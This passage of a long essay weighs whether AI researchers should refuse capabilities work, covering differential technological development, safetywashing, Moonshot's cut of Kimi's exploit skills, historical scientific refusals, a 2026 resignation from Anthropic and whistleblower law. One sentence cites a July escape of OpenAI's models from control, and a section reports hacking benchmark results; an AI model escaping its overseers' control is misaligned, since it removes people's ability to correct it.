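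Buterin's emphasis on decentralisation sets him apart from Bostrom, who listed surveillance among the technologies worth pursuing because it makes regulations easier to enforce. Buterin regards concentrated power as a danger in itself, so he prefers protections that don't require people to hand control to a government or company. Attackers can also use many defensive tools, and *Beyond Defensive Technology* considers technologies that would work only when used for defence.

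In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin accepted that defences might not be ready in time if superintelligence came within a few years. He suggested making people legally liable for harm their AI causes. If that proved too weak, he wanted international bodies to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. So even Buterin doesn't think speeding up defence removes the need to be able to slow AI down.

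### A third option for people who refuse

The critics' dilemma assumes that an engineer who refuses to build AI does nothing else of value. If the refusal delays AI, the engineer can try to make up for the lost benefits by working on medicine. If it doesn't, the engineer can still reduce the danger by working on defence or safety.

In the earlier example, one engineer's refusal delayed AI by 32 minutes over three years and led to about 190 deaths on the illustrative figures, or 3,700 at the ceiling. Suppose the engineer spent those years helping to develop a treatment that will save 100,000 lives a year. Bringing the treatment forward by 17 hours would save 190 people, and two weeks would save more than 3,700. A good engineer on a small team could plausibly do this, but only if the next applicant for the medical job would have been slower.

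If everyone stopped, it would be much harder to make up for the delay. On the same illustrative figures, a year's halt would lead to 3.1 million deaths. To save as many people, the researchers who stopped would have to bring 31 such treatments forward by a year.

Defensive work also suits people who have to act alone. The unilateralist's curse is that one overconfident developer is enough to release a dangerous technology. Sandberg points out that the same dynamic helps when a technology is protective, since only one funder has to recognise its value. An engineer can write a tool that repairs insecure software without permission from OpenAI or China.

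Pay is an obstacle because few hospitals or universities can match a frontier company's salaries. Nielsen (2024) describes the broader problem as aligning a liberal society's values and institutions, including its markets, with differential technological development. Sandberg notes that academic research readily follows funding, perhaps too readily. More grants for protective work could therefore attract researchers who wouldn't take a large pay cut for the sake of their principles.

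### Does medicine need general models?

Specialised AI works best on well-defined problems with plenty of data. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that biologists had worked out over decades, so it had a precise question and a large collection of correct answers. Few medical problems are like this. Alzheimer's, for example, has no cure, so there are no records of cured patients for a model to learn from.

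Rentosertib and other drugs developed with specialised AI tools are already in trials with patients, but results from general models are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Google tested an "AI co-scientist" built on its general model Gemini. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them suppressed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. That year the non-profit FutureHouse also used Robin, a group of AI agents built on general language models, to look for treatments for a common form of blindness. Robin suggested experiments, analysed the results and identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a possible treatment.

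Experiments on cells are much weaker evidence than trials in patients, so specialised AI is ahead for now. But its lead partly reflects how long drugs take to develop, since general models could do little useful biology when scientists designed today's leading candidates. The co-scientist and Robin also read the scientific literature, came up with hypotheses and proposed ways to test them, which AlphaFold can't do. Amodei has this kind of work in mind when he predicts a century of progress in a decade. If he is right, specialised tools would probably provide only a small part of the benefits.

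A researcher who won't help train the next general model can still apply existing ones to medicine. Refusing therefore risks losing only the extra benefit that better general models would bring. Nobody knows how large that benefit is. It may be modest if existing models can already do most of a biologist's reasoning and laboratories are the main bottleneck. If today's models are good at suggesting new uses for old drugs but poor at understanding ageing, it could be most of what AI could do for medicine.

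Governments could make the same choice by restricting large general training runs while allowing specialised ones. Computing power would be a useful dividing line. DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold over a few weeks on hardware roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 of the graphics chips of the time. Eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 are about as fast on paper, and Yudkowsky and Soares would let people keep that many without monitoring. Even their very strict treaty might therefore allow another AlphaFold, though not another Gemini. But a ban on large general runs would also hold back some biological models. Their developers now start from a general language model and train it further on data from cells, so these models benefit from each new general model.

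### When safety research makes AI more capable

Safety research has a different problem, which is that it can also make models more useful, as training from human feedback did. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tested an early version of that method by showing people pairs of short video clips of an AI system's behaviour and asking which was better. They trained a second model to predict people's choices, then rewarded the system for behaviour the second model rated highly. With about 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

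The researchers hoped to give AI systems goals that people can't easily write down. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on GPT-3, along with examples of good answers written by people. Human judges preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. By their judgment, the training improved the answers more than making the model over a hundred times larger did. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and launched it that November, and its success drew heavy investment into AI.

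Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, defended it in 2023 by arguing that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what AI systems could do, with a more sudden jump in capabilities later. Companies also had such strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions that they would probably have found something similar before long. But then the safety benefits would have come before long too, so a safety researcher who excuses a discovery's side effects on these grounds also has to give it less credit for its benefits.

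Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a more general pattern across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, weighted to capture most of the variation between models. They then compared the models' rankings on safety tests with their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

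The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for a popular test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. For measures of whether a model's confidence is justified, it was about 0.95 when the measure also rewards correct answers, but only about 0.2 when it looks just at how well confidence matches accuracy. On a test of knowledge that could help people make weapons, the correlation was strongly negative, because more capable models had more of this knowledge.

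These results show that a company could raise its truthfulness score just by training a bigger model, and then present the improvement as safety progress. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". The results don't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. Safety researchers can add more by working on problems that don't improve as models grow, such as overconfidence, or that get worse, such as dangerous knowledge. But even when a test's scores correlate only weakly with capabilities, the methods researchers invent to raise those scores may still make models more capable.

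### What Moonshot removed from Kimi

To learn how one safety measure affects one model, developers have to train the model with and without the measure, because comparing many models can't show this. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company tried to limit how much the model would help hackers, since nobody can recall its weights once people have downloaded them.

Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. The company traced this to security material in the model's training data and security exercises among its practice tasks. It removed both but kept ordinary coding. Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to take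 over the program and run code of its choosing.

A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The version trained with the security material therefore scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and removing that material took away only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. Most of the rest probably came from getting better at programming in general, since a programmer who understands a complicated program well enough to repair it also knows a lot about how to break it.

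The cut looks larger if one counts failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The version with the security material was also close to the top of the scale, so a harder test might have shown a bigger difference. But Moonshot designed and ran the test itself. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an independent test in which the released model did about as well as an Anthropic model from June at breaking into three simulated computer networks. Removing the security material clearly didn't make Kimi bad at hacking. People who download the weights can also train the model on material that Moonshot left out.

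Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would advance the state of the art in hacking, but it never promised to make Kimi harmless. Maier reports that Moonshot considers Kimi weaker than closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek scored 85.7%, slightly higher than Kimi. Hackers could already download that model, so probably neither the cut nor Kimi's release made much difference to them.

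The released model is still excellent at programming. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Developers can evidently remove some dangerous material and still have a very useful general model. But an engineer who joins a frontier company hoping to separate the dangerous skills from the useful ones should expect only partial success, at least with hacking. AlphaFold doesn't have this problem because it can't write code.

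### Can anyone predict which technologies will be dangerous?

In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret and let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help design the stealth bomber. AI researchers may not be much better than those censors at recognising the military uses of their work.

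Medical AI can also be dangerous. In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported changing one of their drug-design models to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and several compounds it predicted to be even deadlier. A specialised model can therefore help someone plan a massacre, even though it cannot escape human control.

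Sandberg, who tells Ufimtsev's story, thinks prediction is sometimes possible. It is easier when the danger comes from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could foresee that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Sandberg also warns that general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge, because their effects are unpredictable and usually mixed.

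It is therefore hard to say whether the next general model will do more good than harm. But the engineer who fears superintelligence can rely on an easier prediction, that training ever more capable general models is a more direct route to it than predicting the shapes of proteins. The fear is about general ability, which defines these models and which companies improve one model at a time. The prediction could still be wrong, for example if a method invented for biology made general models much better. That is a reason to reassess a project as it develops and the researcher learns more about it.

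### Can the label excuse ordinary capabilities work?

Most capabilities researchers could describe their work as medicine, defence or safety. If hoping that a model will one day cure cancer made a project medical research, the pre-training job would count. Even a sincere believer in differential development can use the idea to support building the technology that others most fear, as Bostrom did in 2002 when he argued for getting superintelligence early.

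Safety measures can also be adopted formally but do little in practice. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that needed a code. Sandberg writes that the military resented the locks and was slow to adopt them, and that it may have deliberately set the codes to a string of zeros. An AI company could similarly employ a large safety team and ignore the team's findings.

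This is a good reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't show that all work is equally dangerous. Ren and colleagues suggest defining safety research more strictly, as work toward goals that are empirically separable from general improvements in capability. The definition would exclude many projects that merely sound protective. If applied too strictly, it would also exclude useful safety work that happens to improve capabilities, perhaps including training from human feedback. A researcher deciding whether to join such a project has to compare how much it would improve safety with how much it would advance capabilities.

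### Questions to ask about a project

A researcher who is considering a project in medicine, defence or safety could ask:

1. Who would use the results first? Vaccine makers would be the first to use a better model of viral proteins, whereas a cheaper way to train any large model would soon reach frontier companies.
2. Does the work need a more capable general model than those that already exist? If so, its benefits depend on somebody doing the work that the researcher refuses to do.
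3. Would a larger model solve the same problem without any special effort? If so, the project probably adds little to safety.
4. Has anyone measured the effect by training a model with and without the change? Moonshot's comparison showed both that its cut worked and that most of the danger remained.
5. Would attackers or defenders gain more, and how quickly could each use the results? An attacker needs only one flaw in a program, while defenders have to find it, repair it and persuade people to install the update. A tool for finding flaws may therefore do more good if defenders get it several months early.
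6. Who would do the work otherwise, and would they do it as well?
7. Which result would be a reason to stop or to keep a method secret? It is easier to answer this before the project has produced something that a frontier company wants to buy.

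## What happens when scientists refuse or speak out?

A researcher who decides in advance what would justify stopping may one day have to act on it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat, still worried about a German atomic bomb, moved from Britain's project to the Manhattan Project. In March 1944 he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up on a bomb, Rotblat asked to leave the Los Alamos laboratory. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

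When Joseph Rotblat asked to leave the Manhattan Project, security officers had a file accusing him of planning to take secrets to the Soviet Union. He could show that parts of it were invented, but he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. The official reason was worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland and died in the Holocaust. After the war he moved into medical physics.

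Los Alamos tested a bomb about seven months after Rotblat left, and nothing suggests that his departure delayed it. Because he had promised to keep quiet, his leaving couldn't persuade anyone else to go. In a 1985 memoir, he recalled why colleagues with similar doubts had stayed. Most often, they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers.

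Rotblat had far more influence later. He helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Resigning probably made him more credible, but physicists who stayed to the end also campaigned for arms control. Speaking out from inside the project was no more effective at the time. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other project scientists signed a petition urging President Truman to hold back from using the bomb on Japan, but it didn't reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima.

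The mathematician Norbert Wiener refused to send one of his wartime reports to an engineer at Boeing. *The Atlantic* published his letter of refusal in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*. Wiener thought guided missiles could only kill civilians indiscriminately, and said he would no longer publish work that might help militarists do such damage. He admitted that Boeing could get the report elsewhere with some effort, so his refusal was mainly a chance to raise the moral question. He kept his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but gave up military funding, and American and Soviet engineers went on building missiles.

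### Pauses that whole groups joined

In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put genes from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria that might infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories around the world complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous.

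The pause lasted seven months and did little harm. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982, so at worst some patients probably used animal insulin for a few months longer. The pause held because only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and no company yet had a product at stake. Berg wrote in 2008 that such an agreement would be harder to reach by then because so many biologists worked for companies. One of the eleven, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

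Governments can also impose a pause. Gain-of-function research includes experiments that make a virus more contagious or deadly to study it. In 2012, leading flu researchers voluntarily stopped some of this work for a year after two teams made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on flu and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists with existing grants to pause too.

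Some virologists complained that the funding pause held up work on treatments, and officials exempted several of the roughly twenty projects affected. Laboratories with private or foreign funding could continue throughout. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals. The review didn't settle the argument, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

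Rotblat and Wiener suffered for their refusals, and their governments' projects went on without them. The biologists and the US government stopped the experiments that worried them, at least among researchers who agreed to the pause or needed government funding. But the pauses covered only a few kinds of experiment, and the rest of biology continued. There are few frontier AI companies, as there were few recombinant DNA laboratories, but a pause in training larger models would affect the companies' main product.

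### Why Jacob Coxon left Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training research, the same kind of work the engineer was offered, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026), he had come across Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, and a former colleague described him as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks about as well as his peers. On 8 September 2026, aged 27, he announced in a series of posts on X that he had resigned.

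Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Nolan reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation, while Anthropic's understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private.

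According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, one of Coxon's posts also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, nonetheless complains that Coxon never says what people are supposed to do. Coxon asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to "call for different conditions", which they could do without resigning.

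He lost money by leaving Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been there for four months and that employees must stay for six before they own any of the shares they were granted. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI and might benefit if a rival suffered, but he criticised OpenAI just as publicly. Giving up the Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't bear on whether he was right.

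Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." He was warning about where competition would lead and had no particular wrongdoing to expose, although some headlines called him a whistleblower.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that staff "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more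 senior employees tend to be more worried. He said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

Sceptics such as Hamiel were not persuaded. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Hamiel (2026) calls the prediction of extinction "absolutely preposterous" and thinks people at AI companies absorb it from one another. That is a good reason not to treat agreement among colleagues as independent confirmation, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. But Hubinger and Marks did confirm that people building AI at Anthropic really hold these fears, which outsiders couldn't easily check.

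### What followed, and what the resignation caused

By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February had drawn about one million, and Jan Leike's similar complaint when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about six million. paddo thinks the difference came from colleagues' public agreement. This is plausible, but the *Wall Street Journal* had also published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and the escape of OpenAI's models in July had already alarmed people.

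Other departures that year drew less attention. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Joe Benton, who had led a safety team at Anthropic, had moved to METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Two days after Coxon's posts, NBC published interviews in which both warned about the speed of progress. Engels and Benton left their companies but kept working on the danger, while Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

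Politicians reacted within days. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said Washington needed to wake up, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Party leaders were slower. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Republican speaker planned a vote on data centres but gave no sign of a wider AI law. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

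Coxon's posts almost certainly caused many of these statements, since the politicians were responding to them. The posts did much less to cause the legislation under discussion. Six House members had proposed mandatory security audits in July, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune described a bill on catastrophic risks the same month. Two days after the resignation, Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, but he was already drafting it. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors the day after Coxon resigned, and the legislature must have passed it before then.

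The companies' responses are harder to judge. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company would keep testing its models aggressively and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was open to slowing down. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published a post favouring slower development two days before Coxon resigned, and in July many employees had asked for ways to slow AI. Altman later wrote, in a reply quoted by Reece, that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks".

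Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but both developments he says changed his mind came before Coxon resigned. Coxon may have affected the timing, or made it easier for rivals to agree in public, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell. The day after the essay was published, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree". They agreed more about the danger than the remedy, since Coxon suggested a temporary ban might be necessary and Amodei wants only to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the company winning the race should help set its speed, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

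BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that President Trump, by contrast, said on 10 September that he had no concerns about AI causing extinction. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that he then rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". Later in September, the White House reached an accord with AI companies that, by Amodei's account, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. It is therefore hard to say whether the warnings hardened or softened the president's position.

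There is no sign that Coxon's resignation itself slowed the development of any model. OpenAI had started training a significantly more powerful one on 28 August. The loss of his work probably made no more difference than the 32 minutes in the earlier example. If his resignation mattered, it was because of what he said and who agreed with him. Rotblat had to leave in silence, so his departure could not have had that kind of effect.

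### What researchers owe the public if they stay

Most worried researchers haven't resigned, and those who stay may still have substantial obligations to the public. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computing professionals, last revised its Code of Ethics in 2018. Under the Code, members should avoid harm, be honest about what their systems can and can't do, and report signs of risk. If managers don't act, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but only after a careful assessment, because misguided reports can do harm. Members should take extraordinary care with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members should reassess it often while people use it, or not deploy it.

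The Code doesn't require anyone to quit or to stop building more capable AI. It is also weakly enforced. The ACM can expel a member, but nobody needs to belong to it or hold a licence to train a large model. An expelled AI researcher could therefore keep working, unlike a doctor who loses a licence. This makes the Code more useful as an account of what the profession expects than as a deterrent.

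Honesty about risk is the least demanding of these duties. It applies both to people who think the danger is small and to people who are afraid, and it rules out exaggeration as well as false comfort. Davila Montenegro (2026) notes in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that Coxon said people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and warns against repeating the claim as though it set a date. If Coxon is right that some executives express fear only in private, those executives break this duty more clearly than an engineer who says nothing, because the public relies on what executives say.

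Researchers can also refuse a particular task. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company helped the US military analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract, but other companies took over the work and the project continued. Refusing a task is easier to defend than refusing a whole career, since the researcher can say exactly what is wrong with the task. A pre-training engineer could, for instance, decline to start a run before the security team had finished its checks. A colleague might start it instead, but if several engineers refused together, managers would at least have to ask why.

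Acting together also spreads the burden, as it did for the flu researchers who jointly announced their pause in 2012. Someone who says "I would stop if the others did" but won't sign a conditional pledge with reasonable terms is just making an excuse.

### What whistleblower law protects

People who report wrongdoing can lose their jobs, so some governments protect them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees can also report violations of the Act. They can report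 to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on the company's response.

The Act has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably leaves out most pre-training researchers. Older California law protects employees in general, but mainly when they report lawbreaking. Second, the Act protects reports to officials and managers, but not posts on social media.

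European Union law is broader in some ways. The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who reasonably believe that what they report is true. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. People can report within the company or to the authorities. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually three months, or if they have good reason to think there is an imminent danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage, which would include extinction. But the report must still concern a breach of EU law that has happened or is very likely to happen, and most frontier researchers work outside the EU.

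Neither law fits Coxon's case well. He hadn't seen anyone cut corners, and racing towards superintelligence isn't illegal. The laws do much more for a safety tester who finds that managers hid a dangerous result than for a researcher who thinks the whole enterprise is reckless.

Contracts can deter people from speaking out even when the law allows it. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left that year and refused to sign. He expected this to cost his family about 85% of its wealth. After journalists reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from their promises. Kokotajlo's refusal had a clearer effect than most resignations because it challenged a rule that a single company could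 change quickly.

### Should safety researchers take public positions?

Safety researchers disagree about whether candour requires them to volunteer their views or only to answer honestly when asked. Some campaigns want every researcher who would prefer a global halt to say so, including those who work at frontier companies. Politicians are unsure whether the danger is real, and they look to the people closest to the technology for guidance. If those people talk about promising research without mentioning that they would prefer a halt, listeners may conclude that the experts have things under control. Companies also cite their safety research as a reason to let them continue, so people can easily mistake safety researchers' silence for approval.

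Many researchers who reject this advice don't support a halt, because they think it politically impossible, likely to go wrong or unnecessary, and they resent the suggestion that they must be hiding their real opinion. Those who do support a halt doubt that a few dozen employees would change minds when famous scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton have already spoken. Another objection is that speaking out reduces a researcher's influence. A company may stop approving interviews by someone who embarrasses it, and colleagues may listen less to a known critic. On this view, researchers should argue in internal memos and meetings, because persuading managers to delay one unsafe release might do more good than giving ten alarming interviews.

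The campaigners answer that each researcher's silence makes it riskier for the next one to speak. If a dozen respected people at one company spoke plainly, others could do so without seeming extreme. They suggest that a researcher on a podcast could say in a sentence that the situation is reckless and a halt would be better, then go on to talk about technical work. If an employer forbade even that, they think the researcher should consider leaving and say why.

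The reaction to Coxon gives some evidence about how risky it is to speak out and whether doing so makes a difference. Hubinger and Marks said alarming things while they worked at Anthropic, which suggests that candour there is less risky than some people feared. The risk might be much greater at a company that takes the danger less seriously, or for someone junior. The reaction is also evidence against the claim that a few more people speaking out makes no difference, since members of Congress quoted Hubinger's words as well as Coxon's concerns. But passing a law takes much more than public attention, and a thousand similar statements might attract less attention than the first two.

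The argument from influence is strongest when researchers can name something their influence has achieved, but it is a poor excuse for saying something false. Researchers can decline an interview or keep to technical subjects without deceiving anyone. A researcher who tells a senator that the company has the problem under control, while believing there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, is deceiving someone who especially needs the truth.

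### Who owes more?

These duties don't fall equally on everyone. Under the ACM's Code, leaders, including people with informal influence, have a heightened responsibility. This makes sense because senior researchers know more, the public gives more weight to their views, and they can often change a plan instead of only objecting to it. If Marks is right that worry increases with seniority, the people with the strongest duty to speak also have the most concerns to raise. An intern who knows little about the company's plans has a much weaker duty.

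Skill matters mainly because exceptional researchers are harder to replace and their warnings are harder to dismiss as ignorant. This gives skilled people stronger reasons to consider refusing, but it doesn't entitle the public to their talent, so Wiener, for example, was not obliged to give anyone his next paper.

People who contributed to a danger have a more personal duty to reduce it, as in the earlier example of the poisoned teapot. Rotblat spent much of his later life trying to limit the consequences of the bomb he had worked on. The duty would also apply to Coxon, who had spent three years making models more capable. Under the ACM's Code, those responsible for unintended harm should likewise undo or mitigate it as far as possible. The duty is weaker for people who couldn't have foreseen the danger. Safety research or public work can do more to reduce the harm than resigning alone.

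A researcher whose shares would rise with the next model should say so when giving an opinion on whether to build it, just as a doctor should disclose payments from a drug company. The researcher should also be suspicious of arguments for staying when staying is profitable, and could ask a friend with no shares to check them. Someone who has already sold shares worth millions can afford to leave, while a colleague on a work visa, or one with a family to support, like George the chemist, would give up much more. It is reasonable to expect more of researchers who can afford to leave.
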